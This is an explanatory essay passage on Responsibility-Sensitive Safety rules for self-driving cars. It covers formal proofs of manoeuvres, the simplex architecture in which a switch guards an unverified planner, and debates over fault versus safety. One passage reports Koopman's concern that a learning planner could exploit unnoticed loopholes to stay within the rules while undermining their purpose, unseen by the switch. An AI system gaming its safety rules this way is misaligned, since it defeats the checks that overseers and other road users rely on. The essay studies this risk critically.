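It means that if condition $A$ holds when the car starts manoeuvre $\alpha$, the manoeuvre will finish, $B$ will be true at the end, and $S$ will be true throughout. For the following-distance rule, $A$ is that the gap is safe, $\alpha$ is the delay followed by braking, $B$ can be that the car has stopped, and $S$ is that the cars have not collided.

Statements like this can be joined. If $\alpha$ takes the car safely from $A$ to $B$, and $\beta$ takes it safely from $B$ to $C$, then $\alpha$ followed by $\beta$ takes it safely from $A$ to $C$. An engineer can therefore split a long manoeuvre into stages and prove each one separately. For pulling over between the two vehicles in the next lane, the stages are:

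1. Open up enough distance from both vehicles and match the speed of the one in front.
2. Move into the next lane.
3. Move onto the shoulder.
4. Stop at the chosen place.

The engineer works out the conditions backwards. To stop at the right place, the car must reach the shoulder with enough road left to brake. That requirement becomes part of the goal of stage three, which needs its own starting condition, and so on back to stage one. The engineer repeats the process for merging behind both vehicles. The complete safety condition is that the starting condition of at least one plan holds, and the proper response is to carry out that plan.

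People still choose the stages and the manoeuvres. *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (Hasuo, 2023), a set of slides for a workshop talk, describes a software tool that checks each logical step. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a regulator could check a rule without deriving it. According to the National Institute of Informatics' *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2022), deriving a rule for a complex scenario takes only a few weeks.

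Hasuo's slides also compare a planner on its own with the same planner guarded by either the original RSS rules or the goal-aware rule. In one scenario, the planner alone cut in dangerously. With the original rules it never reached the shoulder, but with the goal-aware rule it braked, merged behind the other car and stopped at the intended spot. In another scenario, all three versions reached the shoulder safely, but the goal-aware version was faster because it accelerated and merged in front of the other car.

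The second result is more surprising because it shows that a proof can allow a car to drive less cautiously. The original rules gave the planner no assurance that accelerating would end well, whereas the proof of the new rule had established this in advance. But two illustrative runs provide little evidence of how often the method would help in ordinary traffic.

### Rules for junctions

Junctions are harder to verify than lane changes because each driver's choice depends on the other's. Either car may be approaching, waiting, braking or crossing. A proof has to cover every combination, and it is easy to make mistakes when listing them by hand.

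Haydon and colleagues studied a car that turns right across the path of an oncoming vehicle, where traffic drives on the left. They described each vehicle in its own diagram, which showed its possible modes and the events that switch it between them, and their software combined the diagrams. The researchers chose the proper response, and an algorithm worked out a condition under which that response avoids a collision. An engineer had guided this step in the pull-over work.

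A computed condition can be safe but useless if it is almost never true, because the car would hardly ever be allowed to turn. Haydon and colleagues therefore tested the condition for excessive caution as well as safety, and found that it was not overly conservative. That result applies to one oncoming vehicle and one chosen response, and a junction with a cyclist or a second lane would need a new derivation.

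They also cite a case that shows why intersections need their own rules. Other researchers had used an open-source library of RSS rules to guard the automatic driver in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car still behaved dangerously at an intersection because the library was essentially applying the following-distance rule, which doesn't cover crossing traffic.

### Guarding an unverified planner

Even a complete set of proved rules would not show that a particular car obeys them. Modern planners combine numerical optimisation with machine learning, and proving anything about their behaviour is very hard. Hasuo's solution is the simplex architecture, which has three parts:

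- A complex planner drives most of the time and aims for comfort and progress as well as safety.
- A simple controller can carry out the proper responses.
- A switch monitors the safety conditions. When they are about to fail, it hands control to the simple controller, and it can hand control back once a condition holds again.

The safety proof depends only on the switch and the simple controller. Engineers can replace or retrain the planner without redoing the proof, because the switch overrides the planner before it can break a rule. This makes the method practical for existing cars.

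The guarantee covers only the situations that the rules cover. In Hasuo's definition, a car complies if, at every moment, at least one rule's safety condition is true or the car is carrying out a proper response that began while its condition held. Compliance guarantees no collision if each rule covers every road user who matters in its scenario. A rule about the car ahead cannot provide that guarantee when another car is approaching from the side, as in the CARLA case.

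Where no rule applies, the planner works on a best-effort basis, with no proof of safety. Hasuo acknowledges that the number of driving scenarios is huge and that covering them would take enormous effort. He argues that a partial list of rules still protects the car in the scenarios it covers, and that a proved rule remains proved, so the list can only grow. This is a good argument for deriving more rules, but it does not show when the list would be long enough. The car must also recognise which scenario it is in, and the proof of a rule doesn't establish that the car will do so.

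The switch can have more than one fallback. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* extends dFHL so that a proof can cover both the assumptions made about other road users and what the car does if those assumptions fail. In its pull-over example, the goal-aware rule assumes that the other cars keep a constant speed. If one of them speeds up or slows down, the car falls back to ordinary collision avoidance. It is still protected against a crash but is no longer guaranteed to reach the shoulder. Drivers often change speed when someone merges in front of them, so the car may lose the stronger guarantee while it is pulling over.

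*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) models the same pull-over manoeuvre in Event-B. In this method, engineers start from a simple model and add detail in stages, proving at each stage that the new model is consistent with the previous one.

Machine-checked proofs of RSS itself appear to have advanced slowly since then, with no clear successor to Strauss and Mitsch's in 2025 or 2026. There is also little sign that production cars use the formally verified rules, although Strauss and Mitsch report that Mobileye bases its self-driving car on the original RSS model.

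In related work closer to real driving software, *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) examined the part of Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, that steers and accelerates the car along a planned path. Ishii proved properties of a simplified model in KeYmaera X, then checked in simulation how well the real software met the model's assumptions. The simulated car came within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres of its target points and about 0.8 m/s of its target speeds.

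The study does not use RSS, but errors of this size would affect the distance RSS requires. In the 50.4-metre example, a following car travelling 0.8 m/s faster than planned would need about 5.4 metres more.

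## Whether avoiding fault amounts to safety

An RSS proof shows that a car will not be responsible for a collision. Whether that makes the car safe was disputed from the start, partly because of how the model's makers presented it. Intel launched RSS in Seoul on 17 October 2017 as a formula to ensure that a self-driving car "does not cause accidents for which it can be blamed". The company also promised certainty about liability when a car has no driver. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and one of the model's three authors, said that "the ability to assign fault is the key". He called on industry and governments to write standards that would settle fault definitively.

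Some observers asked whether safety and assigning fault were the same thing, and Yoshida put the question to Koopman and Cummings for EE Times that month.

### Crashes that somebody else gets the blame for

Koopman, who would test the following-distance formula two years later, liked the proposal. He thought engineers could hardly measure whether a car was safe enough without a precise definition of "safe", and he agreed with Mobileye that accumulating test miles would not be enough. He told Yoshida that equating "safe" with "not my fault" had pitfalls but was a reasonable place to start.

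One pitfall was hard braking. If self-driving cars made panic stops where gentler braking would do, they could provoke crashes for which other people were at fault. Suppose a self-driving car travels at 25 m/s and a human driver follows 50 metres behind, the two-second gap that learners are taught. The human takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². If the self-driving car brakes at 4 m/s² too, the cars stop 25 metres apart. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the human hits it at about 38 km/h. (A human who braked at 6 m/s² would stop in time.)

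Under the RSS rule for following, the human is at fault in that crash for not keeping a gap of at least 64 metres, whether or not the self-driving car had a reason to brake. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, which applies the model to common types of crash, explicitly allows the front car to brake as hard as the assumed maximum.

IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* describes "phantom braking", in which a car suddenly brakes hard for no obvious reason and may cause a rear-end collision. Experts first blamed such crashes on human drivers following too closely, but that became harder to accept as reports accumulated. By May 2022 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had received 758 complaints about phantom braking in two Tesla models. This figure counts complaints rather than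 crashes, and the cars had a human at the wheel. The complaints show that the behaviour Koopman described is real, but not how often it would cause a crash in a car that follows RSS.

### The stolen gap

Koopman's best example is a line of self-driving cars in one lane, with a single gap that has half a car's length to spare. A human driver cuts into the gap, then brakes hard to increase the distance to the car in front.

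With the parameters of the 50.4-metre example and cars 5 metres long, that gap is 52.9 metres. Once the human has moved in, 47.9 metres of empty road remain for two gaps that should total 100.8 metres. Every car behind the human has to drop back 52.9 metres before all the distances are long enough again.

If a human driver cuts in 10 metres ahead of a self-driving car and brakes at 8 m/s², whether they collide depends on how hard the self-driving car brakes. If it also brakes at 8 m/s² after its 0.3-second delay, it needs about 9.5 metres and just avoids a crash. If it brakes at 4 m/s², the rate its following distance is normally based on, it hits the human's car. The next car in the line can stop either way, because it started with its full following distance of 50.4 metres. The human cut in recklessly and is responsible, so the RSS guarantee holds even if there is a crash.

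Koopman accepted that RSS probably provided for this, but asked what would happen if a self-driving car learned a similar trick without ever breaking its own safety rules. RSS forbids this particular cut-in, but he meant loopholes nobody had noticed yet, which measurement uncertainty or pessimistic assumptions might create. He argued that a machine-learning system would probably find them because it has no common sense about the spirit of a rule. His objection is hard to answer because he identified no specific loophole, but it is also hard to dismiss. The switch in Hasuo's simplex architecture steps in only when a rule is about to be broken, so it would not stop a planner that uses a loophole to stay within the rules.

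The example also raises a problem of fairness, because human drivers can't see the distances RSS uses to assign fault. At 25 m/s, the parameter sets compared earlier give required gaps from about 23 to 102 metres, so two similar-looking cars could have very different limits. Koopman asked whether a self-driving car would be free of blame if a human edged one inch over such a line. He wanted fault rules that people could understand and realistically follow. He also expected that large safety buffers in heavy traffic would lead other drivers to cut in. He said that a car that had a huge number of crashes would be a bad design even if humans were to blame for every one.

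### Proof and testing

Cummings objected to the word "provably". She told Yoshida that roboticists had published provably safe navigation methods before, and that what computer scientists consider mathematically safe is still not what test engineers mean by safe. A proof applies to a model of the car under stated assumptions, but a test engineer wants to know what the actual car does, including when an assumption fails.

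Cummings had in mind something like a pilot's licence. US aviation rules make pilots demonstrate knowledge in several areas, including how to handle known risks, and she thought self-driving cars should have to demonstrate the limits of their competence in situations from the mundane to the life-threatening. "On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" had argued against counting miles to establish a tiny crash rate, but her proposal calls for well-chosen tests, not a billion hours of driving. People would have to agree on those tests, and she saw no industry consensus even on minimum safety standards.

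### Shashua's reply

In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (28 November 2017), Shashua rejected the idea that RSS was meant to make manufacturers immune to liability. He wrote that human judgement includes "avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame", and that RSS was an attempt to formalise all of that judgement.

Shashua pointed out that under RSS a green light never gives a car the right to hit anyone, and that the car may break traffic law to avoid a collision. But it may not cause a separate crash to do so, even one that looks less serious, because such judgements are subjective and the car might not know about a baby in the back seat. He added that society could choose to allow such trade-offs under a principle he called "blame transitivity", which Mobileye had left out of RSS. This principle would make whoever started a chain of events responsible for all of it.

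The reply adequately answers the suspicion that RSS would let a car drive into someone as long as it had right of way. It is a much weaker answer to Koopman's argument, because in a provoked crash the car brakes lawfully and someone runs into it, so it has not failed to evade a danger. Shashua's forecast of a thousandfold improvement likewise covers only collisions *caused by* a properly engineered self-driving car. Because RSS leaves out blame transitivity, a car can also set off a chain of braking and bear no responsibility for the crash at the end of it, a gap Shea-Blymyer and Abbas later identified.

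The reply did not end the argument about liability either. In Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018), Shashua was still answering the charge the following May. He said the model was meant to address what safety means and whether a self-driving car can guarantee it, and that without one such cars would "remain a science project". But liability was clearly among the company's concerns. In its analysis of crash types, Mobileye hopes for a "safety seal" that would first of all create a safer product, and would also protect manufacturers from "unreasonable and unwarranted liability". A company can reasonably want both, but a rule written to settle liability need not cover the crashes that a car provokes.

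### From blame to a duty to avoid crashes

The RSS paper changed between versions. In one 2017 version, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list four common-sense rules, none of which is a duty to avoid a crash that somebody else is causing. They call the last safe moment before a dangerous situation the "Blame Time". That version does require a "minimal evasive effort" in a few cases. For example, if another car cuts in too close, the car behind must brake at no less than a set rate, whether or not that is enough to prevent a collision.

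A later revision renames the moment of danger the "Danger Threshold time" (though "blame time" survives in one definition) and adds a much broader duty. It works like this:

1. The situation is dangerous and the other car has not responded properly.
2. The self-driving car predicts that the other will keep its present acceleration, or keep braking until it stops.
3. It looks for a manoeuvre that avoids a collision on that prediction and ends the danger within a set time.
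4. The manoeuvre must stay within limits on acceleration and braking, and must begin in a way that respects the car's duties to everyone else.
5. If such a manoeuvre exists, the car has to carry it out.

Under the earlier wording, the car behind in the stolen-gap case could brake moderately, hit the car that took the gap, and still be blameless. Under the later wording, it must brake at 8 m/s², because that would prevent the crash. This changes what RSS requires, and it goes further than Shashua's reply, which describes what a car is *allowed* to do to escape.

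The new duty also seems to cover some panic stops. If the driver behind is already too close and has not dropped back, a self-driving car must take a safe alternative to braking hard if it has one. But the duty begins only once the situation is dangerous. When the driver behind has just enough room, the car is still allowed to brake at the assumed maximum for no reason. If that driver then reacts more slowly than the parameters allow, the gap becomes unsafe, and it may be too late by the time the car has a duty to ease off the brakes.

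### Thirty-seven kinds of crash

Shashua argued that to fault RSS, critics would need to find a crash in which it assigned blame in a way that contradicted common sense. Mobileye had looked for one in an NHTSA study whose 37 scenarios covered 99.4 per cent of six million crashes, but according to Shashua, "They all fit into the RSS model," and the company had found no counterexample elsewhere.

Mobileye's published analysis excludes scenarios that involve only one road user, such as vehicle failures, loss of control and collisions with stationary objects, and it leaves unstructured roads to a later article. It names about fourteen scenarios, including four kinds of rear-end crash that it attributes to the same fault, the following car's failure to brake properly.

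The analysis shows that RSS gives an answer for those scenarios, which is useful because ordinary rules of thumb are often vague about what counts as a safe merge. It is weaker evidence that the answers match common sense. Mobileye worked out each verdict and judged for itself whether people would agree, without asking drivers, juries or crash investigators to judge the same cases independently. The scenarios also come from a 2004 database of crashes of human-driven cars. If self-driving cars cause trouble by behaving in ways that human drivers don't expect, as Koopman feared, those crashes are unlikely to reveal it.

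### Where the verdicts look wrong

The same document contains a case that comes close to meeting Shashua's challenge. A car on a minor road enters a junction without right of way but leaves a car on the main road enough room to stop. The main-road driver fails to brake and hits it. Under RSS, the main-road driver can bear all the blame, but Mobileye concedes that people would often assign some of it to the other car.

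Mobileye argues that RSS has to be sound in only one direction, meaning that a self-driving car must never be blameless under RSS if people would blame it. This defence succeeds if the self-driving car is on the main road, because RSS is then stricter with it than people would be. But the self-driving car may be on the minor road, and Mobileye presents its ability to merge assertively from there as an advantage. If it pulls out and an inattentive driver hits it, it is blameless under RSS even though many people would partly blame it. Separate software could make the car obey every stop sign, but that protection would come from traffic law, not RSS.

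A child chasing a ball at 10 km/h from behind a parked car may become visible only when the self-driving car is 0.3 metres away, measured along the road. To be sure of stopping, the car would have to pass every row of parked cars at less than 1 m/s, even with five metres of clear road beside them. Mobileye considers that too defensive. Under its rule, the child is at fault if the car was driving at a reasonable speed and met three conditions from the moment the child became visible until the car stopped or the collision happened. The car must not have sped up, it must have braked, and its average speed must have been lower than the child's.

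This rule works better as a safety rule than as a statement of common sense, since few people would blame a small child for running after a ball. A car that averages less than 10 km/h between first sight and impact will usually do limited damage, and the rule holds a faster car responsible. This definition of fault therefore takes some account of how badly people get hurt, unlike the rule for rear-end crashes.

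Shashua's ban on trading one crash for another raises the opposite problem. Suppose a pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, and the car can miss them only by scraping an empty parked car. If the scrape counts as a separate crash, RSS forbids it, and would blame the car for the scrape but not for hitting the pedestrian. The hidden baby is a good reason for caution when two crashes look similar, but a much weaker one here.

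### Responsibility and causation

More recently, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) have criticized how RSS treats responsibility. In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, they point out that RSS holds road users responsible for departing from the proper response without explicitly considering what caused the crash. Causation matters when people assign responsibility, especially in law.

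Their alternative measures how far one road user restricts another. Let $V_j$ be the size of the set of accelerations that road user $j$ could choose without a collision. Compare its value when road user $i$ does what it actually did with its value when $i$ does what people would normally expect:

$$\text{FeAR}_{i,j} = \frac{V_j(\text{expected}) - V_j(\text{actual})}{V_j(\text{expected})}$$

(The full definition adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero and limits the score to between −1 and 1.) A positive score means that $i$ reduced $j$'s options, and a negative score means that $i$ increased them. When a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and the pedestrian slows down, the robot scores 0.3 and the pedestrian −0.1.

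The measure gives graded answers, whereas those from RSS are often all-or-nothing. In one simulated case, a road user speeds up towards another who is braking gently ahead, and they collide. The one behind scores 0.5 for its effect on the one in front, but the one in front also scores 0.2. Under the RSS rule for following, gentle braking would carry no responsibility. In another case, two paths cross, and a road user who slows down restricts the other more than one who speeds up and clears the way. So a hesitant car is not necessarily considerate, which fits Koopman's remark that a self-driving car has to play well with others.

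When two road users accelerate from opposite sides into a third who is standing still, this measure gives each a score of zero, because the other would have caused the collision anyway. RSS handles this case better, since it holds both responsible for failing to brake. The scores also depend on what counts as expected behaviour, and George and colleagues suggest that RSS could supply that standard for road traffic. A car that did exactly what RSS prescribed would then score zero by definition, and the original disagreement about fault would return.

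Mobileye's standard no longer rests on fault alone. The company defines a critical perception failure as one that will lead to an accident, and the definition does not mention who is to blame. Mobileye also says that in planning, the future depends on what the self-driving car decides to do. Koopman worries about panic stops because of this dependence. The company's 2024 standard rules out unreasonable risk, but how far it protects the driver behind depends on whether a needless stop that ends in a rear-end crash counts as a failure. The direct check would be to compare how often cars running RSS and human-driven cars are hit from behind on the same roads, whoever is at fault.
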